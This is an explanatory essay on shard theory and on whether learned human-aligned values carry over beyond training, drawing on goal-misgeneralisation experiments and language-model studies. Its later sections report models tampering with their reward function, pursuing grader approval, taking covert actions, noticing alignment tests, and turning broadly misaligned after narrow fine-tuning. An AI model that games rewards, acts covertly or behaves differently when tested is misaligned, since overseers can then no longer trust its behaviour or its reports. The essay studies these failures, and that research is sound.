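# Whether human-aligned shards keep steering AI well beyond their training, up to superintelligence, and what that would do to the world

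## What shards are and what it means to leave the training distribution

Shard theory is an account of how a system that learns from reward comes to have values. *Shard Theory*, a series of twelve online essays by Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022), develops it for people and artificial neural networks. Quintin Pope was then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. They propose that a mind has many shards rather than a single goal that it pursues everywhere. A shard is a partial influence on the mind's decisions that past rewards built up and that operates only in certain circumstances.

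Shard theory belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human values. Developers can train a system only on a limited range of situations, and it will later meet others. Even if training produces shards that encode human values, they may not steer the system well in situations unlike any in training, including those that only a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would meet or create. Whether they do depends a good deal on how shards form, so David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), an early overview, described a research programme on the link between a learner's schedule of rewards and the values it ends up with.

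### From a reflex to a value

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward (in software, a number), and changes so that whatever led to the reward becomes more likely to happen again in similar circumstances. Credit assignment is the step that determines which thoughts and decisions led to the reward. A reinforcement event is a moment when reward strengthens the computations that led to it.

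Pope and Turner's main example is a baby with a pouch of juice. The baby's genes supply a simple circuit that releases reward when the tongue detects sugar. Early on, the baby happens to grab a pouch lying in front of it and drinks. The sugar triggers the reward, and credit assignment strengthens something like "grab and drink the juice in front of me". At this stage the baby has only a reflex, which works only when a pouch is in view.

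Meanwhile, the baby's brain is learning to predict what it will see and feel next, and in the process it builds a world model, a picture of how things are and what would follow from an action. Suppose the world model represents a pouch as being behind the baby. The baby happens to turn round and sees the pouch, which triggers the old reflex. Credit assignment then also strengthens turning round when the world model represents juice behind the baby. After many such episodes, the influence no longer depends on seeing a pouch and is attached instead to the world model's concept of juice, wherever the juice may be.

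Planning also develops through reinforcement. A baby's brain can already predict the effects of its movements, so it can follow a simple rule such as "if this movement would bring a juice pouch into view, make it." Following the rule leads to reward, which strengthens it. Other shards form at the same time, perhaps including one for approaching friendly adults. A baby that keeps turning between the juice and the adult reaches neither, so learning tends to discourage this switching and the brain has to settle on one plan.

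Pope and Turner describe this process as bidding. A bid is a shard's push for or against a plan being considered. The juice shard bids for plans that the world model predicts will end in juice, and perhaps against plans that it predicts won't. Bidding is a metaphor, and a shard need not be an agent with its own plans. It bids in whatever ways have worked before. If calling up a memory of juice at the right moment has led to juice, that habit gets stronger, but a tactic that never occurred can't have been strengthened.

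A shard is a set of context-dependent influences on decisions that grew out of similar past reinforcement events. Its activation context is the set of internal and external circumstances that determine when it influences decisions and how strongly. The theory is also meant to explain values such as friendship. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of someone whose friend smiles. The smile triggers reward, credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, and a "friendship shard" begins to form.

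### Why the value is about juice and not about reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that training a system on reward does not necessarily make it want reward. He defines a "reward optimiser" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. In his account, reward strengthens the thoughts that are present when it arrives. Someone eating pizza with friends has been thinking that the friends are fun, the shop is near and the slice is within reach, so credit assignment strengthens those thoughts. It strengthens a thought such as "this will activate my reward circuitry" only if the person was already thinking it.

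The same reasoning applies to a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's computations about rubbish and bins. If it later works out that the button changes how it thinks, those computations would lead it to judge seizing the button a poor plan, because reinforcing itself for pressing the button would make it stop clearing rubbish. On this view, reward shapes the robot's values without necessarily becoming one of them.

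This matters for human-aligned AI because a system that pursued only its reward signal would have no concern for people to carry over to new situations. But the mechanism that makes a shard for human welfare possible also makes unintended goals possible. Turner points out that if a system gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as hard for reaching red objects. Reward for helping people likewise strengthens whatever went along with helping them, such as pleasing the person who gives the ratings. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

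Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher who wrote a long appraisal of the theory in December 2022, thought Turner's conclusion was too strong. He argued that as tasks become more varied, fewer accidental features correlate with reward on all of them, so training should increasingly favour agents that represent and pursue reward itself. Turner had partly agreed, noting that a broad curriculum might reinforce thoughts about reward from many tasks at once. He had also said that he had not yet analysed systems that first learn from text, and conceded that most people, given a choice between pizza without the pleasure and the pleasure without the pizza, would probably take the pleasure. His essay originally suggested that its main lessons hold for reinforcement learning in general, but in September 2023 he added a note that it addresses one family of training methods, model-free policy gradients.

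The caveat about text proved important, because language models read about reward before they receive any. In a later essay on his website, TurnTrout, Turner withdrew the argument that a system early in reinforcement learning won't yet know what reward is, and he now rates direct pursuit of reward as more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. His main evidence is an Anthropic experiment in which researchers nudged a Claude model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Models often exploit badly specified tasks, for instance by writing the expected test answers into a program, but Turner counts this as a different failure. The low count is decent evidence that the model had no strong tendency to tamper. It is weaker evidence about motives because, as Turner says, different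 motives can produce identical behaviour.

### Human-aligned shards and the evidence from people

A human-aligned shard is one that steers towards things people value, such as their safety, freedom or welfare. A system could have such a shard alongside others that are indifferent or harmful, just as a kind person may also be vain.

Pope and Turner argue that such shards can form because they already have in people. Humans are the only known minds that plainly care about other people and not merely about sensations. If the theory is right, they learn to care within one lifetime, from reward circuits that don't encode friendship or justice. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, introduced Pope in a 2023 interview by describing shard theory as a perspective that focuses on what AI training and learning within a human lifetime have in common. Pope tentatively estimated that about 60% of the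 available evidence on how training criteria relate to learned goals comes from human learning, far more than from present-day machine learning.

The argument depends on human values being mostly learned, which Geoffrey Miller, a professor of evolutionary psychology, disputes. In *The heritability of human values* (2022), he called the theory a relatively "blank slate" view at odds with behaviour genetics. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait across a population that genetic differences account for. Miller cites a 2015 analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, in which average heritability was 49% and the family environment that siblings share typically had a negligible effect. For political values, heritability is about 40%. He adds that if genes only set up a few reward circuits before birth and experience did the rest, heritability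 should fall as people grow up, but for many traits it rises. Estimates for intelligence increase from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher whose work on the brain influenced the theory, replied that he would expect heritability to rise. Genes help determine what a person finds rewarding, and two people with similar reward circuits will tend to drift towards similar ways of living and thinking, but this takes time. A child whose temperament would make authoritarian ideas attractive can't adopt them before encountering them. Pope similarly replied that he had always assumed genes explain roughly half the variation in a typical trait, and that the reward system keeps exerting pressure throughout life. Byrnes also thought the word "values" was causing confusion, because Pope and Turner use it for what he would call "desires", such as a liking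 for one particular river or neighbour, and nobody thinks there is a gene for each of those.

These replies seem to meet the statistical objection, because heritability is a ratio of variances and a trait can be both highly heritable and entirely learned. Another part of Miller's case is harder to answer. He suspects that evolution made human reward circuitry rich and hard to manipulate, and Byrnes agrees that it is intricate, guessing that a description would run to thousands of lines of code. If ordinary human kindness depends on those thousands of lines, the human example shows only that a very particular reward system produces kindness, not that a reward signal written by engineers will. Byrnes notes that engineers do have advantages that parents lack, because they choose the reward function and may one day be able to read a system's plans before rewarding them. The human evidence also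 has a limit that neither side's genetic arguments address, which is that every person whose kindness we have observed had human powers and faced human choices.

### Four ways to leave the training distribution

The training distribution is the range of situations a system learned from and how often each came up. A situation unlike these is out of distribution. Situations can differ from training in several ways, and a shard that handles one kind of difference may fail under another.

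The mildest shift is a new input. Suppose someone hands the juice-loving child a can with an unfamiliar design. The juice and the child's abilities are the same as before, but the can looks different. The shard activates only if the child recognises the can as juice. A medical chatbot faces this kind of shift when a patient describes familiar symptoms in unfamiliar slang.

The child can also gain new options. As an adult with a salary, they can buy one carton of juice or ten thousand. The juice is the same, but the early rewards never had to separate "some juice" from "as much juice as possible", because a baby could not get enough for the difference to matter. Those rewards therefore didn't determine which of the two the adult would want. For any learned value, greater ability opens choices between things that used to go together.

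New concepts change how a learner describes a situation. The child grows up, studies chemistry and comes to think of juice as water, sugars, acids and a few aromatic compounds, which a laboratory can mix without any fruit. Using the old concept, they may be unable to say whether that mixture is juice, or may give an answer they would reject on reflection. Alignment researchers call such a change an ontological shift when it affects the basic concepts a system uses to describe the world.

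Finally, a system can cause the shift itself. Our juice-lover might join a drinks company and invent something that drives juice off the market. She would then have to act in a world that her own decisions had changed. An AI faces a self-generated shift like this when its discoveries change technology, and through it what people do and ask for. This is the worst case for testing, because the situations that matter do not exist until the system has acted, so developers cannot collect examples of them beforehand.

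All four can occur together in what may be called a superintelligent domain, an area where the system understands and can do far more than any human. For example, a system might understand the chemistry of grief well enough to design a treatment that ends mourning in an afternoon and leaves memory intact. The patients' reports would be unlike anything in its training data, no doctor would ever have had the option, and the system's own concepts may divide up "grief" in ways psychiatry never has. Once many people had taken the treatment, customs around death would change, and so would the opinions anyone might consult to judge whether it was a good idea. A shard for human welfare would have to bid for or against this plan with no past case that settles the question.

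AI systems may reach such domains at different times. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt. Mathematics is a fairly safe domain for a system to surpass people in, because people can check a proof they could not have found, but they have no comparable way to check whether ending grief is good for those who are grieving.

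### Where the theory stands

Chan's appraisal condensed the research programme into nine theses, which remain the handiest summary of it:

1. Shards are a good model of what agents consist of.
2. Most shards concern things in the agent's world model, and few concern raw sensation or reward.
3. Active shards bid for plans, in ways that reinforcement learning has shaped.
4. The reward function is a poor guide to what the trained agent pursues.
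5. The more agentic shards, those that pursue a goal strategically in every context, gain control over time.
6. The values that form depend heavily on the path training takes and rather little on the network's architecture.
7. Designers can reliably shape an agent's final values through the schedule of rewards.
8. Goal misgeneralisation is not a separate problem for alignment, because designers who understand how values form can aim for good values directly.
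9. The theory describes human value formation well.

Chan liked the theory's ambition but doubted much of its detail. He found no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for identifying an agent's shards from a description of the agent. The theory also did not specify what form bids take, how much weight each shard has, or how the planner combines the bids. These gaps are serious for anyone who wants to predict behaviour in new situations. If a system acts badly, one can always suppose that the good shard was inactive or that it was outbid, but one cannot tell which without a way to find shards in a network.

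Chan addressed the claim that designers can reliably shape values by citing small networks trained on the same arithmetic task with the same data and settings, which reached noticeably different internal solutions depending only on their random starting point. This is a toy case, and networks with different internals can behave the same way, but it counts against assuming that a known curriculum produces known values.

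He also offered a simple model of how some shards might displace others. Each shard *i* gives its preferred action a score *z<sub>i</sub>*, and the agent follows that shard with probability *e*<sup>*z<sub>i</sub>*</sup> divided by the sum of *e*<sup>*z<sub>j</sub>*</sup> over all shards *j*. Two shards with equal scores each prevail half the time. If further reinforcement raises only one score by 3, the other shard's share drops to about 5%. A strategic shard could bring this about by steering the agent away from situations that would activate and strengthen its rival. Real networks may not combine influences this way, but the model shows that a shard can lose most of its influence on behaviour without being corrected or removed.

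Turner later explained why he had stopped developing the theory. He got stuck and burned out before getting past introductory material. Some readers told him that everyone already knew the theory, but they didn't seem to him to understand it, and he felt he was failing to convey his intuitions. Theory also seemed less pressing before he had confirmed that real networks develop several situation-dependent shards. He turned to experiments, and took later work on a maze-solving network as evidence that they do. He has since left LessWrong, the forum where most of this debate took place, for TurnTrout, partly because of LessWrong's standards of discourse. In his later essay on reward, he still uses the vocabulary of shards and says in passing that alignment looks "way easier" to him than it did in mid-2022.

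Pope has become even more optimistic, or at least more outspoken. In forum comments that use GPT-4 as an example, he argues that an AI's values come overwhelmingly from its training data and that human values are easy for a network to learn and act on. He predicts that simple methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which bases the reward on people's ratings, will most likely work even on superhuman models, though nobody has yet tested them there.

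The forum discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* covers how well the theory applies to models that reason at length before they answer. One contributor judged that it describes current language models fairly well but is dangerously incomplete as a guide to smarter ones, because nothing in it rules out a more reflective system becoming a single-minded maximiser or learning to pursue reward after all. That seems about right. Shard theory offers a useful vocabulary and a plausible account of learning, but it is not developed enough to settle by itself what a superintelligence would do.

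### Four conditions for success

For things to go well outside the training distribution, a human-aligned shard has to become active in each new situation, or it won't influence the decision. Its concept also has to fit the situation. A shard that favors "welfare" helps only if what the system now represents as welfare is still something people would want. The shard has to keep its influence as it competes with other shards, and as further training or the system's own reasoning may change the system, and the outcome has to be good.

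If each of the four conditions had a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, all four would hold only about 66% of the time. These figures are illustrative, and safeguards outside the system might catch some of the failures. The condition about outcomes differs from the rest because the world can still go badly when a shard works as intended. A system may faithfully protect its own users at everyone else's expense, or several well-meaning systems may together produce a result that none of them was aiming for.

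## Whether a learned value becomes active in unfamiliar situations

Pope and Turner hold that a shard influences decisions most strongly in situations like those that reinforced it. In very different situations, it may have little or no influence, so a system could have a real concern for people that doesn't affect its decisions when it matters.

How familiar a new situation is depends on which features the system has learned to respond to. The baby's mature juice shard can activate without a pouch in view, so a pouch in the next room counts as a familiar situation. Developers don't choose these features directly and usually can't see them.

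### Evidence from people

Pope and Turner support the claim with cases in which human kindness changes with the setting. The philosopher Peter Singer imagined someone walking past a pond where a small child is drowning, who could save the child by ruining an expensive pair of shoes. Most people would wade in, yet few send the price of the shoes to save a child far away. Pope and Turner argue that this is because most of the rewards that built up people's concern for children came face to face, for instance when a child smiled at them. Seeing a child in danger therefore activates that concern more strongly than merely knowing of one.

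Pope and Turner explain insensitivity to numbers in the same way. People will pay more to protect a thousand children than to protect one, but far less than a thousand times as much. On their account, concern for others is strongest in encounters with one person at a time, because most of the reinforcement happened there, and nothing in those encounters would have made that concern grow in proportion to the number of people. They doubt that the cause is an inability to multiply.

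Their other case is the obedience experiments that Stanley Milgram ran at Yale in the early 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give a man in the next room stronger and stronger electric shocks whenever he got an answer wrong. The shocks were fake, and the man was working with the experimenter. About two thirds of the volunteers went to the highest setting. Pope and Turner suggest that people learn to obey from parents and teachers, so an authority figure and an official-looking procedure activate obedience very strongly. This fits Milgram's variations on the experiment. The share who went to the highest setting fell to 40% when the victim sat in the same room, and to about a fifth when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, even though the volunteers thought they were doing the same harm in each case.

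These cases are weaker evidence than they look, since psychologists knew all the findings before shard theory existed. Pope acknowledged on AXRP that most of the theory's successes with human behaviour are explanations of familiar facts. He pointed out that it does rule some things out. For example, it correctly implies that people won't commonly be anxious around tall sunflowers, because no inborn reward circuit responds to them. But almost any account of fear would have the same implication.

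ErisApprentice, in a 2024 essay also called *Shard Theory*, objects more specifically that the theory's stress on context resembles what psychologists know about conditioning but leaves out top-down influences in the brain, which may make human values less tied to particular settings. The response to Singer's pond example supports this. Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference, and some readers have since given away a large part of their incomes to strangers abroad. An AI that reasons at length before it acts might extend its concern in a similar way, by asking who a plan would affect. But it might not, since many people find Singer's argument convincing and give no more than before.

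### From conversation to planning

Suppose developers reward an assistant for kindness over millions of conversations, each with a single user who describes their troubles. Later the same system has to plan a country's hospitals using budgets, travel times and demand forecasts. Nobody in this input is upset or asking for help. The system may know that longer journeys will kill some patients, but its care may be weak because the features that triggered it in training are missing.

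A learned value can still become active in unfamiliar situations. If training attached care to the general concept of people coming to harm, as the baby's juice-seeking was attached to the concept of juice, then a forecast of deaths would be enough to activate it. Learned influences can also spread much further than developers intend. In emergent misalignment, for example, training on a narrow bad habit makes a language model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Shard theory allows for both narrow and broad activation and doesn't predict which a given training run will produce.

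A small calculation shows how much a shard's activation can affect the system's choice. It is a simplification, because the theory does not say how bids combine. In it, each shard *i* has an activation *a<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1 and makes a bid *b<sub>i</sub>* for each plan. A plan's score is the sum of *a<sub>i</sub>* × *b<sub>i</sub>* over all shards, and the system picks the plan with the higher score. Plan A keeps a small rural hospital open. The care shard bids +2 for it, and the task shard, which favours saving money, bids +1. Plan B closes the hospital, and the care shard bids −2 for it while the task shard bids +3. The task shard's activation stays at 0.8.

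| Activation of care | Score of plan A | Score of plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 + 0.8 = 2.8 | −2.0 + 2.4 = 0.4 | A |
| 0.4 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | −0.8 + 2.4 = 1.6 | Tie |
| 0.2 | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 | −0.4 + 2.4 = 2.0 | B |

The choice flips when the care shard's activation falls to 0.4, half that of the task shard. Only the care shard's activation changes between rows, while its ratings of the two plans stay fixed. A developer who tested this system in conversations, where care is fully active, would see it choose A every time. It would still choose A as situations became less familiar and care faded from 1.0 to 0.5, so its behaviour would not reveal the shrinking margin.

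The problem gets worse when the care shard's bid doesn't scale with the number of people affected. Suppose the plan now covers the whole country, and closing hospitals saves much more. The task shard's bid for plan B grows with the savings, but the care shard's bid stays at −2 because it formed in encounters with one person. Once the task shard's bid for B passes +6, plan B wins even if care is fully active.

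Combining the bids differently would change these thresholds. For example, if the care shard could veto any plan it bid against whenever its activation was above 0.1, plan B would lose in all three rows. Safety therefore depends as much on how a network combines its influences as on which influences it has.

### The coin and the cheese

The best-known experiments on whether learned goals carry over used small game-playing networks and date from 2021 to 2023. They are old for this field, but the games are simple enough for an observer to tell what an agent is pursuing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation experimentally. They distinguish it from a failure of ability, such as an agent running into walls in an unfamiliar level.

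Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test, which compares two probabilities of the path *τ* that an agent follows in a new environment. The first, *p*<sub>agt</sub>(*τ*), is averaged over goal-seeking agents with many different goals. The second, *p*<sub>dev</sub>(*τ*), is averaged over "devices", which respond to their surroundings without aiming at anything. The agent misgeneralises if it earns little reward and *p*<sub>agt</sub>(*τ*) is on average greater than *p*<sub>dev</sub>(*τ*). When they tried this on a grid of squares, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-seeker had produced the paths that led competently to where the goal used to be, and about 0.07 for paths that wandered at random. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in large environments.

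The main experiment used CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and earns reward only by touching a coin. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the far right, and then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases in which it got that far. The part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The same training run had therefore tied the part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward to two different features, neither of which was the coin.

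A success rate can hide this kind of failure. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent that ignored the coin still ran into it in 55.50%. The standard agent's small advantage may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues got similar results in mazes. A simulated mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner kept going there when the cheese was somewhere else. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In another game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test, keys outnumbered chests two to one, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before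 opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory. Because keys were scarce throughout training, the agent had no chance to learn that extra keys could be useless.

### Two readings of the maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a project that Turner supervised, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of these maze networks, which had 3.5 million parameters. In training, the cheese had always been in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. They ran the network in new mazes with the cheese elsewhere and counted only the 5,239 runs in which it reached a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the top-right corner. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of those runs.

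A statistical model that used only three distances predicted the network's choices correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The network was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close to the fork and close to the top right corner. Straight-line distance from the fork mattered even after the researchers had allowed for the number of steps, although it is of no use to an agent that has to walk around walls. The researchers concluded that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of cheese, much as seeing a drowning child activates concern in Pope and Turner's account.

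The researchers also found parts of the network that carry this influence. Eleven of the 128 channels in a middle layer tracked the position of the cheese. By changing one number out of 32,768, the researchers could often send the network to a spot they chose, as if the cheese were there. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must track it too. When they subtracted the activity that the cheese normally produced, the network usually behaved as if there were no cheese. They could also strengthen the pull of the corner, and could make both edits at once without either interfering with the other. This is good evidence for the central claim of shard theory, that a trained network can contain separate influences that take effect in different circumstances.

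Some people think this network's training failed, because the designers wanted a mouse that goes to the cheese and theirs missed it at more than a quarter of the forks. Pope drew the opposite lesson on AXRP, arguing that one influence in the network steers the mouse toward nearby cheese, another steers it toward the top right, and both carried over consistently from training to testing. He thinks alignment depends less on defining good behaviour perfectly than on whether the link between training and later behaviour is regular enough for developers to learn it by trial and error.

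Pope's reading describes the network better. But the regularity is only partial, since predicting from the three distances removes just over a third of the errors made by always guessing the same outcome. It is also useful only to people who have discovered it. Mini and colleagues found it by running thousands of mazes unlike those in training, which developers can't do for situations that don't exist yet. And a shard for human welfare that reliably stays inactive when people are far away would also be consistent.

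### What decides which feature an agent follows

The cheese moved around a little during training, though Pope, telling the story from memory, spoke as if it had stayed in one place. Mini and colleagues report that sister networks trained with the cheese in a single square, or in a two-by-two block, did not pursue it outside the top right region. Slight variation in the cheese's position was apparently enough to produce an influence tied to the cheese itself, though the networks' tendency to head for the corner faded only with a larger block.

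Similarly, in CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues replicated the original result and then spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level. The resulting agent could handle coins anywhere in the level, including the 80% where it had never seen one. The coin's position only had to vary enough to break the link between "coin" and "far right", without covering every case.

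*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can produce an agent with the wrong goal when such exceptions are rare enough. Suppose the true goal and a substitute call for different behaviour in a fraction *α* of training levels, and scale the reward so that each level is worth at most 1. An agent that always pursues the substitute then loses at most *α* on average. Real training falls short of the best possible average by some margin *ε*. If *α* is no greater than *ε*, training could settle on that agent. For example, if one level in a thousand is an exception and training gets within 1% of the optimum, the score can't rule the agent out. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Which agent emerges depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn.

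Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested methods that search for the levels where an agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved, then train it on those levels. Agents trained this way failed less often than agents given standard training, but some still failed. The approach assumes that developers can create the situations that expose a failure in advance and reward the right behaviour in them, but they can do neither for situations that only a superintelligence will bring about. Trinh and colleagues, in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), instead investigate whether a CoinRun agent can recognise unfamiliar situations and ask an expert for help. Recognising them may be hard, because a level with its coin in the middle looks much like any other level.

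The most systematic study so far suggests that goals carry over in a fairly orderly way. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Most learned one goal and then a second. The researchers then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, running all 276 pairs of 24 objects 100 times each. The agents had never been trained to choose between two objects, so they might have chosen erratically. Brown and Young gave each object a score *s* for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>). Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the rest.

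These preferences reflected each agent's training history. Agents kept some preference for features of their first goal even after training on a second goal that lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, the second round of training strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent formed a much weaker preference for the second goal's new feature than it otherwise would have. Brown and Young also built a simple model of the learning process that predicts preferences from training history alone, and it worked for kinds of training they had not used to fit it.

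This supports Pope's hope that developers can learn how training maps onto later behaviour, at least for coloured shapes in mazes. But the more influential feature can differ between set-ups. Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour did, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Also, if large systems learn in the same order-dependent way, an assistant that already values its users' approval may learn little about their welfare from later training in which approval and welfare still go together.

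### Sound concepts and shallow correlates

The maze and CoinRun agents may never have had a clear concept of what their designers cared about. Language models clearly have many such concepts, but their decisions don't always depend on these concepts. On AXRP, Pope gave the example of *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021), which studied language models that are tiny by 2026 standards.

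Lovering and colleagues started from a puzzling result with BERT, an early language model that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model answered that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences contain the same words. That shortcut had worked in 90% of the training examples where the words overlapped. Yet researchers could use BERT's internal activity to tell who did what to whom with more than 90% accuracy, so the model had the information it needed but its answers depended on something shallower.

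Lovering and colleagues proposed that whether a model uses a sound feature or a shortcut depends on how easily it can extract the sound feature from its internal representations, compared with the shortcut, and on how many training examples show the shortcut failing. They measured ease of extraction by the number of bits needed to convey whether a feature is present, given those representations.

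In the first experiment, a small network learned to classify sequences of ten numbers and could use the presence of a 2 as a shortcut. When the true rule was the presence of a 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network stopped relying on the shortcut once 0.1% of the training examples contradicted it. When the true rule was that the first and last numbers match, which took about a thousand times as many bits as the shortcut, the network kept making errors even when a large share of the examples contradicted the shortcut.

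Lovering and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned language models on 20 sets of sentences to tell grammatical from ungrammatical ones. The easier the sound feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counter-examples to the shortcut a model needed to use it, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another early model. When the sound feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, models used it even if the training data never contradicted the shortcut. These results are correlations, and the researchers note that they have not shown that ease of extraction causes a model to use a feature.

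Even if a model has a good concept of welfare, its human-aligned shards may not respond to it. In ordinary conversations, users who are better off are mostly also pleased, so a model's helpfulness could depend on either welfare or pleasure. Training can separate the two with counter-examples such as flattery, which pleases people without doing them any good, but it may need a great many if pleasure is much easier to detect than welfare. A shard that formed in response to users' pleasure would also have little to respond to in the hospital plan, where there is no user to please, even though the model could explain exactly who would be harmed. A stronger model may represent welfare as readily as pleasure, and would then need few counter-examples or none. Developers would have to measure this, since a model that can talk sensibly about welfare may still base its decisions on pleasure.

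## How far trained values carry over in language models

The game-playing agents learned everything they knew from reward, whereas a language model learns most of what it knows by predicting text that people wrote. Its developers then train it to act as a helpful assistant, partly with examples and partly with reward. Shard theory traces values to reinforcement, so it may not apply to language models at all.

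### Is a model's character made of shards?

The theory fits language models best in how much their conduct depends on context. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth of them were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe and contained no fish. The model then gave no harmful answers to a set of general questions, including one from a user bored on a road trip. When the researchers changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Training had apparently made the model more likely to misbehave in contexts related to the sea, much as Pope and Turner would expect.

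Turner's claim that trained systems don't usually pursue reward holds up less well than it did in 2022. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at several points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy read that graders reward a certain coding style and that another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The other copy read the reverse. The "grader gap" is the difference between the copies:

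grader gap = (use of the style when only the grader likes it) − (use of the style when only the other party likes it)

If one copy uses the style 70% of the time and the other 20%, the gap is 50 points. The gap tended to grow during training, but it stayed near zero for pairs of authorities that didn't include the grader. The late version's honesty also depended far more than the early version's on whether it had read that graders reward honesty.

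This suggests that enough reinforcement learning can make the grader's wishes influence a model's behaviour in their own right. It doesn't show that o3 is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because the measure also counts a model that pleases the grader as a means to something else.

The theory has more trouble explaining where a model's values come from. Fine-tuning can turn a model malicious by strengthening certain features of its internal activity. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced those features to their likely sources among a million web documents and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. According to *Story Imprinting* (2026), assistants also absorb traits from human characters in stories, and absorb more from characters that resemble them more closely. The models weren't rewarded for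 learning from these texts, so the theory can account for such traits only if "shard" includes influences learned by prediction.

Dubiński and colleagues instead describe personas, which are characters that a model has learned to play. Shards and personas suggest different things about how values spread. Each shard has its own history, so changing one need not change the others, whereas a persona's traits come as a set because they occur together in human writing. For example, a character who sabotages a colleague will probably also lie. If training pushes a model towards one of a character's traits, the others may follow. The two ideas are compatible, since a model could play different personas in different contexts.

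Current models also reason in writing before they act, which early shard theory hardly considered. They can use this reasoning to apply a general rule to a case unlike any in their training. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, researchers trained o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about written rules against covert action. Across diverse tests, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, though rare serious failures remained.

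Models can also reason about the test itself, and OpenAI cautions that this may have made the results look better than they should. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning that included no alignment tasks. During that stretch, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%.

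A model that usually behaves well may behave badly in a new situation for at least three reasons. The value behind its good behavior may not have become active, a different value may have determined its behavior, or the model may have misunderstood the situation. Experiments can help distinguish these. If correcting a mistaken belief restores good behavior, the belief was probably at fault. If reminding the model of the value is enough, the value was probably present but inactive. If neither works, a different value is probably driving the behavior.

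### A narrow bad habit with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant answered every coding request with insecure code, without being asked to and without warning the user. The model went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, a result they named emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original experiment, report that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

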